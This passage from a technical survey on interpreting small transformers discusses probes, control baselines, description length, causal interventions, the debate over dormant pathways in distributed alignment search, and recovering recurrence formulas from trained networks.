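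Because a model might encode a function of w rather than w itself, they introduced the *Taylor probe*. It takes a polynomial a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ and a weighted sum of the hidden state, and chooses the coefficients and weights together to maximize the correlation between the two. With enough terms, the polynomial can approximate any continuous function of w on a limited range. It cannot approximate 1/w on a range that includes zero, because 1/w is unbounded there and no polynomial is.

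The larger networks mostly encoded w linearly, and many of the smaller ones did not encode it in any form the probe could find. Three networks showed signs of a quadratic code. Terms beyond w² added almost nothing. Larger hidden states also give a probe more numbers to combine, so measuring how much of the rise with network size came from training would require untrained networks of each size.

A readable w might still be a by-product. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore proposed four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

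1. Its hidden states encode the method's intermediate.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate accounts for almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

Kantamneni and colleagues regard the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. For the third, they reversed the probe and predicted the hidden state from w and w². In many networks, w and w² explained a large share of the hidden state's variance, and they argue that a quantity the network did not use would be unlikely to account for so much of it.

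Later work weakens the link between how much of a hidden state's variance a variable explains and whether the network uses that variable. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes a transformer trained on sequences generated by a hierarchy of hidden variables. A probe could read one of these variables perfectly from the third layer, although the variable explained less than about 10% of the variance there. A network may rely on a variable that takes up only a small part of its hidden state. A large share does not prove use either. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), which also predicts hidden states from variables, states that the method cannot establish what role a variable plays in the computation.

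For the fourth criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues used the backward probe to predict the hidden state for w = 0.5 and inserted that state for every series. They then divided the network's output by the latest x to see which w the network had in effect applied.

| Result of setting w to 0.5 | Networks |
|---|---|
| Success | 4 |
| Partial success, linear code | 3 |
| Partial success, quadratic code | 2 |
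| Failure | 16 |

The four successes are good evidence against x₂/x₁ as the stored quantity. If it were stored, the outputs would have followed y₁ and the apparent w would have varied between series. In the quadratic cases, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the inserted state specified w² but not the sign of w.

The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Replacing a hidden state with one computed only from w and w² erases everything else in it, including information that later layers may have depended on. So a failure could mean that the network does not use w, or that it uses w together with something the experiment erased. Even the successes do not distinguish w from a recoding that a linear or quadratic function of w approximates well over this range.

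The criteria apply only if the method has "an associated, unique intermediate". This condition matters because evidence that a network encodes a quantity cannot establish which method the network uses if two methods share that intermediate, or if one method's intermediate is a recoding of the other's.

### Three methods for one spring

Kantamneni and colleagues then applied the criteria to a mass on a spring, where the condition is harder to meet. The network receives pairs of position x and velocity v at equal time steps and predicts the next pair. Without friction, the motion from one step to the next depends on the spring's frequency ω and the time step Δt. A two-by-two matrix A converts the current position and velocity into their rates of change. They considered three standard numerical methods for computing the next pair. The linear multistep method combines several past pairs and their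 rates of change. The Taylor expansion starts from the latest pair and adds successively finer corrections. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest pair by a single matrix that gives the next pair exactly.

They trained another 25 networks and compared the methods. The scores below are the best in any network. The interventions column instead counts the networks that still beat a constant guess after the researchers replaced a hidden state with one built from the intermediate.

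| Method | Intermediate | Probe R² | Share of hidden state explained | Interventions better than guessing | Probe R² with friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | AΔt | 0.66 | 0.42 | 11 of 25 | 0.51 |
| Taylor expansion | (AΔt)³ | 0.67 | 0.53 | 11 of 25 | 0.25 |
| Matrix exponential | exp(AΔt) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 18 of 25 | 0.54 |

All three intermediates were decodable, and better encoding of each went with better prediction (correlations of 0.73, 0.74 and 0.89). The first two criteria would therefore have supported any of the methods if it had been tested alone. The matrix exponential scored best on every measure, and its best interventions had errors about a tenth as large as those of the other methods. The networks' predictions followed a change in Δt or ω most reliably when the researchers wrote the new hidden states using the matrix exponential.

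All three intermediates were readable because each can be computed from any other, except at isolated points such as exactly half a period. The entries of AΔt that vary are Δt and −ω²Δt. Their ratio gives ω², and ω and Δt determine the other two matrices. Conversely, exp(AΔt) has the entries cos θ, sin θ/ω and −ω sin θ, where θ = ωΔt. The last two give ω², and the sine and cosine then determine θ because the training data never go beyond one full period. An unrestricted probe would therefore read all three equally well, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.66 reflects their format.

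Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the networks used only the matrix exponential, and they tested whether this could explain the probe scores for the multistep and Taylor intermediates. They built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and probed them for all three intermediates. The multistep and Taylor scores were close to those in the real networks. This persuasively shows that such scores, which had looked like positive evidence, can arise without any multistep or Taylor computation. The check would distinguish the methods better if it were also run in reverse, with artificial states built from AΔt and probed for the matrix exponential.

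Accurate prediction is also evidence against the approximate methods. A mass released from rest at position 1 will be at −1 half a period later. A Taylor expansion with three correction terms puts it at 1 − π²/2, or about −3.9. The training data include steps this long, so a network that used this expansion would make large errors.

That argument does not apply to other exact methods. For instance, the next position always equals 2 cos θ times the current position, minus the previous position. A network could predict with this rule while storing only cos θ, which is also an entry of the matrix exponential. A probe for the whole matrix would then partly succeed, even though the network never multiplied anything by that matrix. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out other methods working alongside the matrix exponential.

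With friction, the result was much weaker. The matrix exponential scored only slightly higher than the multistep method (0.54 against 0.51), and all the intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method outside their list, that a motion that decays to zero requires less precision, or that the matrices are harder to encode because more of their entries vary. They had also shortened the time steps, which makes approximate methods more accurate. They advise caution about generalising their conclusion, and note that they studied only small transformers with one attention component per layer, no normalisation and noiseless data.

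A network trained on data of this kind could plausibly use a method outside the list. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to forecast one system and tested it on others. It attributes the forecasts to a *transfer operator*, a rule for how a distribution over possible states moves forward in time, which the model estimates from the sequence itself. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, studied sequences in which each item is a constant c times the previous one plus another constant. In their account, the first layer copies in too large a multiple of the previous item, and the last layer corrects this by subtracting some of it. They did not probe for c, so we don't know whether the network computes it.

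### Untrained networks, random labels and description length

Researchers have developed several safeguards against probes that succeed too easily. Each rules out a particular false explanation for a probe's success, but none was designed to choose between recodings.

One safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained network, a baseline that Sutter and colleagues also used to test alignment maps. If the probe scores as well on a network with random weights, the input and the architecture are enough to explain the score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared probes on trained and untrained versions of a network that builds molecules. The scores differed by at most 0.036 for every chemical property, and for drug-likeness they were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so it had learned something that these probes did not detect.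 *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports the opposite result for a transformer that follows a chain of links from item to item. On an untrained network, the probes for its intermediate steps scored within 0.008 of chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating the random network as the null hypothesis of a statistical test, since a score can be far above chance and still no better than a random network's. It also suggests other comparisons, such as partly trained networks. Passing the test shows that training made the quantity easier to read, but a by-product of training would also pass.

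*Control tasks* address a different worry, that the probe has learned the answers by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define *selectivity* as the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control accuracy.

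| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 inner units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 inner units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish the probes, but the largest one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check, but Pimentel and colleagues object that it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the hidden states came from a random network. Low selectivity can therefore result from hidden states that preserve word identity well, rather than from a probe that is too flexible.

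Number sequences have no recurring vocabulary to tag at random, so they need a different control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values among the examples and reports one minus the ratio of the real error to the shuffled error. Sequence models also need a control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would help a model to answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still outperformed the control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels. When the task was to track whether a count is odd or even, its control probes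 scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%.

These controls cannot distinguish r from 1/r. Shuffling destroys the hidden state's relation to both quantities equally, so if r can be decoded better than its control, 1/r usually can be too.

Description length comes closer because it reflects how hard the labels are to fit. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, while only the sender knows the labels. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without a probe, which takes 5.5 bits per label for 45 equally likely tags. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. If this probe gives the next correct label a probability of 0.9, sending that label takes only 0.15 bits. They retrain on the larger set, send the next block,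 and repeat until all the labels are sent. The labels soon take few bits each if the quantity is easy to extract, but they take many bits for longer if the probe has to memorise thousands of cases.

At ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The code lengths were in the expected order, at about 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. At the next layer, they were 515 and 96 kilobits. Unlike accuracy, code length also gave stable results across probe sizes.

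A version for numerical targets could distinguish r from 1/r. If the hidden state held r and the probe had to learn the curve 1/r from examples, the extra examples it needed would add bits to the message. But sender and receiver agree in advance on the type of probe, and if they chose one with a built-in reciprocal, the difference in message length would nearly vanish. The result would again depend on which functions the researcher regards as simple.

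### Recent comparisons of rival quantities

A high probe score for one variable is little evidence against rival candidates, so the more useful studies probe for several candidates under the same conditions, as the work on planetary orbits and on belief states did. Numbers in language models are a good test case because n and log n can each be computed from the other. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) argues for a logarithmic code, while Cacioli cites probes by Zhu and colleagues as evidence for a linear one. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes those same probes as estimating the logarithm, so part of the disagreement may be about what the probes targeted. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports decoding the logarithm from Mistral-7B with an R² above 0.998 on one dataset.

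Cacioli argues that a linear probe is the wrong tool for telling a linear code from a logarithmic one, because over short ranges a logarithmic code is close enough to linear for the probe to succeed. He instead compared distances between hidden states. The distance between 10 and 20 should equal the distance between 90 and 100 if the code is linear, and be more than six times as large if it is logarithmic. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, logarithmic distances explained 83% to 88% of the variation for numbers, while linear distances explained 14% to 32%. His 26 values ranged from 1 to 1,000, which was wide enough to distinguish the two codes, since a linear function of n explains only 58% of the variance of log n over those values.

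This is evidence about format that a probe score could not have given, but it does not show that the models calculate with logarithms. Cacioli found that in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, pushing hidden states along the direction for log magnitude affected number comparisons 4.1 times as much as pushing them along random directions. In later layers, where the pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

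Other comparisons involve quantities that differ in more than format. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) probed transformers on a Sudoku-like puzzle for individual cells and for larger groups of cells. From the fourth layer on, the group probes were almost perfect, while the cell probes never reached zero error. A researcher who had probed only for cells, the more obvious choice, would have concluded that the network tracked the board fairly well and missed the better-fitting description.

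*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) adds a check on its linear probes, which suggested that predictions improved gradually from layer to layer. To test whether the probes had produced this trend, the researchers removed them and passed each layer's hidden state to the network's own final readout. The results were noisier, but the trend remained. The researchers also tested a rival formula that measures the similarity between examples differently, and found that it fitted the network clearly worse. This comparison is easier than one between w and x₂/x₁ because the rival formula makes different predictions.

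Probes can also fail unexpectedly. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) trained three transformers on a task with a known intermediate state, using only the final answers as feedback. All three answered every test question correctly. In the one chosen for analysis, linear probes at 20 places decoded the intermediate state with at most 23.8% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network may have stored the state non-linearly or in a place that wasn't probed, or it may have computed the answer another way. Conversely, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found intermediates that were easy to decode but that the network did not use to produce its answer.

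For regression, one such alternative route is known in detail. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that in most earlier accounts of the task, the transformer predicts y without predicting the weights. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, gives an explicit two-layer design that fits a straight line to the earlier pairs. Take the pairs (2, 6) and (1, 3), with 5 as the next x. The first layer subtracts the averages, 1.5 and 4.5. The second computes the covariance of x and y, 0.75, and multiplies it by the new x's distance from the average, 3.5, to get 2.625. It then divides by the variance of x, 0.25, to get 10.5, and adds the average y to get 15. Because it multiplies before dividing, the slope, 3, never appears as a separate number in a hidden state. Hagiwara reports an example of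 a trained network that used this design, after allowing for the fact that different weights can implement the same computation. A probe that could divide would still recover the slope from such a network, by dividing 10.5 by 3.5.

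## Changing stored values and watching the prediction

Interventions can show whether later layers respond to what a probe reads, and sometimes also in what form the network stores the quantity.

### Adding to a stored number

Adding a chosen amount to a stored number can distinguish w from 1/w, which swapping hidden states between inputs cannot do, as proved earlier. With w = 3 and x₂ = 5, the prediction is 15. If the network stores w and we add 0.5 to it, the prediction becomes 3.5 × 5 = 17.5. If it stores 1/w, adding 0.5 turns 1/3 into 5/6, and the prediction becomes 5 ÷ (5/6) = 6.

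This comparison assumes that we know how much a push changes the stored number. When we push a real hidden state along some direction, we don't know the size of that change, or even its sign. A network that stores 1/w will also predict 17.5 if the push lowers the stored number by 1/21. One push is therefore not enough to tell which code the network uses, but a second push of the same size begins to distinguish them.

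| Stored quantity | Value here | Prediction after adding 0.5 | Prediction after two equal steps, if the first gives 17.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 17.5 | 20 |
| log w | 1.099 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| 1/w | 0.333 | 6 | 21 |

The last column is the realistic comparison, and its differences are small. They grow with larger steps, much as a probe separates r from 1/r better over a wide range. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided the problem of units by using a fitted probe to find the hidden state that corresponds to w = 0.5, but results obtained this way depend on the format the probe assumes.

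Adding to a stored x₂/x₁ also changes the prediction in equal steps, so the shape of the response does not distinguish it from w, but changing x₂ does. If we repeat the experiment with x₂ = 10 instead of 5, adding 0.5 to w raises the prediction by 5 instead of 2.5. Adding 0.5 to x₂/x₁ raises it by 0.5 × y₁, which is 3 for either value of x₂.

Even a clean result supports only a claim about which function of the ratio varies linearly along one direction at one layer, and how later layers use it. This is narrower than the claim that the network stores w. One layer could hold w and the next its reciprocal, and the two layers would then give different results. A network could also hold both and average the resulting predictions. Adding 0.5 to w alone would then give (17.5 + 15)/2 = 16.25, which fits neither code.

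In that last case, the push also produces w = 3.5 together with 1/w = 1/3, a combination that no series produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural hidden states fill a disk of radius 1. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disk. They also found that three common types of intervention moved hidden states in trained networks away from their natural distribution.

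Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network never uses by itself. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, and hidden states of four numbers. One later unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is not positive, as happens for every natural state of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, as expected, but only because this unit outputs 0.5 instead of zero.

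### Changing one input at a time

Researchers can copy states from real inputs instead of changing stored values arbitrarily, and these swaps are more informative when the inputs are chosen carefully. For example, the base input could be x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6, x₂ = 5, with the intermediate copied from a *donor*, another input that differs from the base in only one number.

| Donor differs in | If the network stores w | If it stores x₂/x₁ | If it stores x₂y₁ |
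|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| y₁ = 8 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| x₂ = 7 | 15 | 21 | 21 |

The prediction stays at 15 when the donor changes an input that the candidate does not depend on, and this donor is different for each candidate. A set of these swaps therefore shows which inputs the copied information depends on, even if nobody knows how the network encodes it.

Ishita Darade and Sushrut Thorat used this design in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained three ten-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. Each network receives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, where 0 means the last digit. For example, 123 in base 7 is 234, because 123 = 2 × 49 + 3 × 7 + 4, so the answer for D = 1 is 3. To get this answer with a formula, one computes Bᴰ = 7, divides to get N/Bᴰ ≈ 17.57, rounds down to 17, and takes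 the remainder after division by 7, which is 3.

The networks gave the right answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B that did not occur in training. Linear probes suggested that the networks followed the formula. At the input position that holds D, the probes read Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. The final answer was easiest to read late in the network, at the output positions. A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D explained only half the variance of the quotient, so the quotient was much easier to read from the hidden states than from the inputs.

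However, the intermediates could already be read fairly well from untrained networks with the same design. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1. Much of the apparent evidence for a staged calculation therefore came from the architecture and the form of the data.

Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the position that holds D, at some or all layers, and left the rest of the network connected.

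| Layers at which they blocked this attention | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First only | 99.83% |
| First two | 73.08% |
| First three | 55.85% |
| Last six | 99.75% |
| Last eight | 91.04% |
| Last nine | 35.06% |
| All ten | 32.06% |

The output positions evidently depend on information from this position and get most of it early. Blocking their access to it in the last eight layers did limited damage, but also blocking access in the second layer reduced accuracy to about a third. The second layer reads the first layer's output. The quotient's probe score peaks later, but the quotient was already easy to decode at that stage, so the timing alone cannot rule it out as the information the output positions use.

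The swaps provide stronger evidence. For each input that the network answered correctly, the researchers chose three donors whose answers differed from the input's, one differing only in N, one only in B and one only in D. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from the D position with what those positions would have read there for the donor. If the output positions used the quotient, all three donors should have changed the answer. In our example, a donor with N = 130 has a quotient of 18.57, so the swap should have changed the answer from 3 to 4.

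| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore used information about D from this position, not the quotient that the probes could read there. The result is also evidence against Bᴰ, which changes with B whenever D is above 0. Like other swaps, it does not show whether the network stores D itself or a recoding of it. Replacing only what the second layer reads produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and the original answer 25.11% of the time, so no single layer carries all of the information. The donor's share ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks.

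N, B and D might still combine at another position before reaching the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections between positions that was enough for the task. The circuits they found kept 28% of the possible connections and still answered 93.4% of cases correctly. Of the 18 connections found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. These connections carried N, B and D to the output positions by mostly separate routes. In 27 repetitions with different thresholds, a connection between the parts for N and B appeared only three times, always at the loosest threshold in the same network.

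This agreement is much closer than the agreement between the language-model circuits described earlier, but the comparison is coarser because each connection joins two positions and ignores the layer. The search also doesn't prove that the circuit is the only sufficient one.

Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to the routes they identified. They used donors to test only what passes from the D position to the output, and did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D. A network could receive the three numbers separately and compute the quotient at the output positions. The experiment refutes the claim, which the probes had made plausible, that the D position supplies the quotient to the output, but it leaves open whether the network computes a quotient at all.

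### The dispute over dormant pathways

These experiments replaced everything the output read from one position. Many others change only a learned direction within a hidden state, such as one found by distributed alignment search. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a direction can pass the test without carrying the variable when the model runs normally.

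Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three inner units with values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so x normally reaches the output through the third. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because the output does not depend on it. The second is *dormant*, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

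Swapping the direction halfway between the first two units from an input of 5 into an input of 1 replaces the sum of the two units and leaves their difference unchanged. The base state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly, although it doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries x to the output. The information about x came from the disconnected unit and affected the output through the dormant one. The parasite features described earlier generalise this problem to directions that the network may use for other purposes.

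Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier work had found that attention components pass on information about which name came first, while the small network in one nearby layer contributes little. The researchers nevertheless found a direction inside that network that seemed to carry the same information. They measured how much of the correct name's lead, in log odds, each swap removed.

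| What they swapped | Inside the small network | In the layer's main hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the small network, leaving out the disconnected part removed most of the effect, and swapping all the values slightly increased the right name's lead. In the main hidden state, which passes on the output of all earlier layers at that position, all three swaps had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues regard only the direction in the main hidden state as faithful to the model's computation. They also found an effective direction inside the small network after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that the direction does not depend on anything the small network learned.

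In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" and regard such directions as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the test can reject a correct explanation. They applied it to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries x. Removing the part of that direction that has no direct effect on the output left only 20% of the swap's effect, so swapping in the value from x = 5 when x = 1 produced 1.8 instead of 5.

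That figure depends on how the test treats the remaining part of the direction. Wu and colleagues use it at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line on which it lies, which amounts to restoring its length. In the copying network, this removes the loss and the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. But the suspicious direction also gives 5 in this version, because the output depends on only one direction and both remaining parts lie along it. With reduced lengths, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect and does better than the third unit. Neither version identifies the right direction in this network, so the broader objection to the test still holds.

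Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from language models. The learned direction inside GPT-2's small network changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing almost half the lead is substantial for one component, since several such components together could change the answer. Both points are reasonable. A component can contribute to a decision without being able to reverse it, but a claim to have located the variable that determines the name needs a stronger effect.

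A second experiment changed facts, for example making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction could simply return the other fact's answer, and would probably not work for facts outside the pair. This objection seems right, but it applies less to the experiment with names, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

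The hardest disagreement is about what counts as the true explanation. The copying network computes x, but it can also be described as computing x − x + x, with two of the copies normally cancelling. The three units can be rotated so that the suspicious direction carries x and the other two directions form the disconnected and dormant pair. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small example. They argue that a similar redescription of a language model would have to mix components that appear to do different jobs, and they think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every layer where such directions exist. Both arguments rest on plausibility, since the result of the swap is consistent with either description.

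### Later tests of learned directions

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding their own pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. On a task that requires "he" or "she", they trained distributed alignment search with the pathways present. When the pathways produced unusual values in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps depended mainly on the pathways. On subject-verb agreement, where the normal signal was stronger, the share ranged from almost none to 76%.

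Liu and Chen's experiments also show a risk of graded changes. They took directions learned before they added the pathways and multiplied each change by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. On the pronoun task, 31% to 77% of the successes then depended mainly on the added pathways, again when these pathways produced unusual values in individual units. So even a direction that the normal model responds to can trigger an unused pathway if the change is too large. Checking that the edited state looked natural helped little, because on this task, by two common measures of distance, edited states that succeeded through an added pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded genuinely.

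These models show what can happen when a suitable pathway exists, but not how often one does. Liu and Chen checked the unmodified models for successes that relied heavily on units outside their usual range, and found them in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the agreement task looked suspicious when the search had to avoid the direction the model normally uses. In models with added pathways, the check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved unusual values in single units, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed within its usual range. It did not cover changes in attention.

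That last gap matters given the results in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The paper compares the effect of each learned direction with that of swapping the whole hidden state at the same place. The swap involves no learning, so it cannot favour any hypothesis. In six small language models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. The excess was usually modest, and holding the model's attention fixed removed more than half of the total excess.

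Swapping part of a hidden state can have more effect than swapping all of it only if the rest of the change counteracts that part. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, the output equals the second, and two inputs produce states that differ by (1, 0). Swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping only along the diagonal changes the state by (0.5, 0.5) and the output by 0.5. This is another example of the dormant pathway. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find such diagonals.

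Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed the role of the reward at the last hidden state, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual training objective, learned directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained the search to match that effect, starting from the same initial directions, the typical difference fell to 3%. At 4,300 of the places inside the models, the learned direction changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant effect in that direction. Most of these changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the input.

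The comparison can show that a learned direction does more than the network does with natural states, but not which description of the network is correct. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their test distinguishes the two readings but does not show which is correct. The comparison can also check the graded experiment with w. A series with y₁ = 7 instead of 6 has w = 3.5, so copying its whole hidden state should also move the prediction from 15 to 17.5, provided that later layers cannot recover the original y₁ from elsewhere. If copying leaves the prediction at 15 but a push along a learned direction moves it to 17.5, the push may have worked through a pathway the network does not normally use.

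## Testing networks on sequences that break the rule

Interventions change numbers inside a network, which can activate a pathway the network does not normally use. A tester can instead leave the network alone and change the sequence. This helps when two rules give the same predictions on every valid sequence but different predictions on invalid ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues, whose example of adding the last three items appeared earlier, used invalid sequences to work out which formula a network follows.

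### Many rules for one sequence

Write q(t) for the item at position t. The original rule is q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) + q(t−3). In a valid sequence, the same rule also held one step earlier, so q(t−1) = q(t−2) + q(t−3) + q(t−4). Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the terms they share and leaves q(t) − q(t−1) = q(t−1) − q(t−4), or

q(t) = 2q(t−1) − q(t−4).

This is why both rules continued 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 with 13 in the earlier example.

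The derivation assumes that the latest item obeyed the rule. Suppose a tester changes 1, 1, 2, 4 to 5, 1, 2, 4. By the original rule, 8 should follow 5, 1, 2, so the 4 is now wrong. The original rule doesn't use the 5 and predicts 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, while the new one predicts 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. The predictions differ by 4, the same amount by which the latest item falls short of 8. The two differences are always equal, so the rules agree exactly when the latest item is valid, and valid data cannot distinguish them.

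Many other rules agree with these two. On a valid sequence, q(t−1) − q(t−2) − q(t−3) − q(t−4) equals zero, so adding any multiple of it to the original rule doesn't change the prediction. Adding it once gives the new rule, and adding it twice gives 3q(t−1) − q(t−2) − q(t−3) − 2q(t−4), which also continues 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 with 13.

Polynomials describe the whole family of rules. The original rule corresponds to x³ − x² − x − 1, and multiplying this by x − 1 gives x⁴ − 2x³ + 1, which corresponds to the new rule. *A Sequence Construction of Cyclic Codes over Finite Fields* (2016) states that, for a repeating sequence, the polynomial of every recurrence the sequence satisfies is a multiple of one smallest polynomial. Rules that use few items correspond to multiples with few terms. In *Computing sparse multiples of polynomials*, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2010) consider finding such multiples probably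 hard in the kind of arithmetic used below. A researcher who compares a network only with known rival rules may therefore miss a short one.

### Recovering a formula from random inputs

Chen and colleagues do not need a complete list because they estimate the formula from the network's answers. They trained transformers, most with two layers, on recurrences modulo 127. They kept only the remainder after dividing each item by 127, so every item is a whole number from 0 to 126.

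In the first of two steps, they find the earlier positions that receive substantial attention when the network makes a prediction. These positions are only candidates, because attention to an item does not show whether or how that item affects the answer. For three-item rules, they also include the three latest positions as candidates.

In the second step, the researchers give the network sequences of independent random numbers and look for coefficients that reproduce its answers. For example, if the network answers 3 after 5, 1, 2, 4, the coefficients of the four items, from latest to earliest, must satisfy 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃ + 5b₄ = 3. Four suitable inputs determine the four coefficients, and further inputs test them. If the sequences followed the rule, the equations would always have 127 solutions, one for each multiple of the expression that equals zero. When no formula fits every answer,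 they search for the one that fits the most answers.

A formula's *agreement* is the share of random inputs on which it matches the network. An unrelated formula would match on about 1 in 127 inputs. High agreement also makes it unlikely that the first step missed a position, because if the network added some multiple of an item that the formula left out, that item's random values would reduce agreement to about 1 in 127.

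The researchers applied the method to networks trained on q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) with some items hidden. For three patterns of hidden items, they recovered three formulas that used other positions and coefficients, with agreement between 90.0% and 98.8%. Each pattern hid at least one of the two latest items, so the network could not apply the original rule directly. For example, if q(t−3) and q(t−4) are visible but q(t−2) and q(t−1) are hidden, the rule implies q(t) = 3q(t−3) + 2q(t−4).

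Chen and colleagues suggest that a network can apply such a formula without reconstructing the hidden items, and that wider networks do better because they can hold more formulas at once. The results on random inputs are evidence that the networks' outputs follow these formulas, but not that the networks skip the hidden items. Another network could compute q(t−2) = q(t−3) + q(t−4), then q(t−1), and then add the two. It would also output 3q(t−3) + 2q(t−4) on every random input. So these networks could be computing the hidden items as intermediates, and this test would not detect it.

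### When networks learn a shortcut

A *shortcut* is an equivalent rule that uses fewer items than the original. It usually needs items from further back, so it cannot make the first predictions. For example, the rule 2q(t−1) − q(t−4) uses two items instead of three, but it cannot predict the fourth item because it needs four earlier positions. Chen and colleagues call the number of missed predictions the *delay*, which is 1 here. The rule q(t) = 2q(t−1) + 6q(t−2) + 9q(t−3) has the shortcut 16q(t−2) + 81q(t−6), with a delay of 3.

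They measured accuracy at each position during training, for three-item rules whose shortcuts had different delays.

| Delay | What the accuracy suggested |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | Networks learned the shortcut readily and the original rule with difficulty |
| 5 or 7 | Networks learned the shortcut first and the original rule later |
| 9 or 13 | Networks learned the original rule without a shortcut phase |

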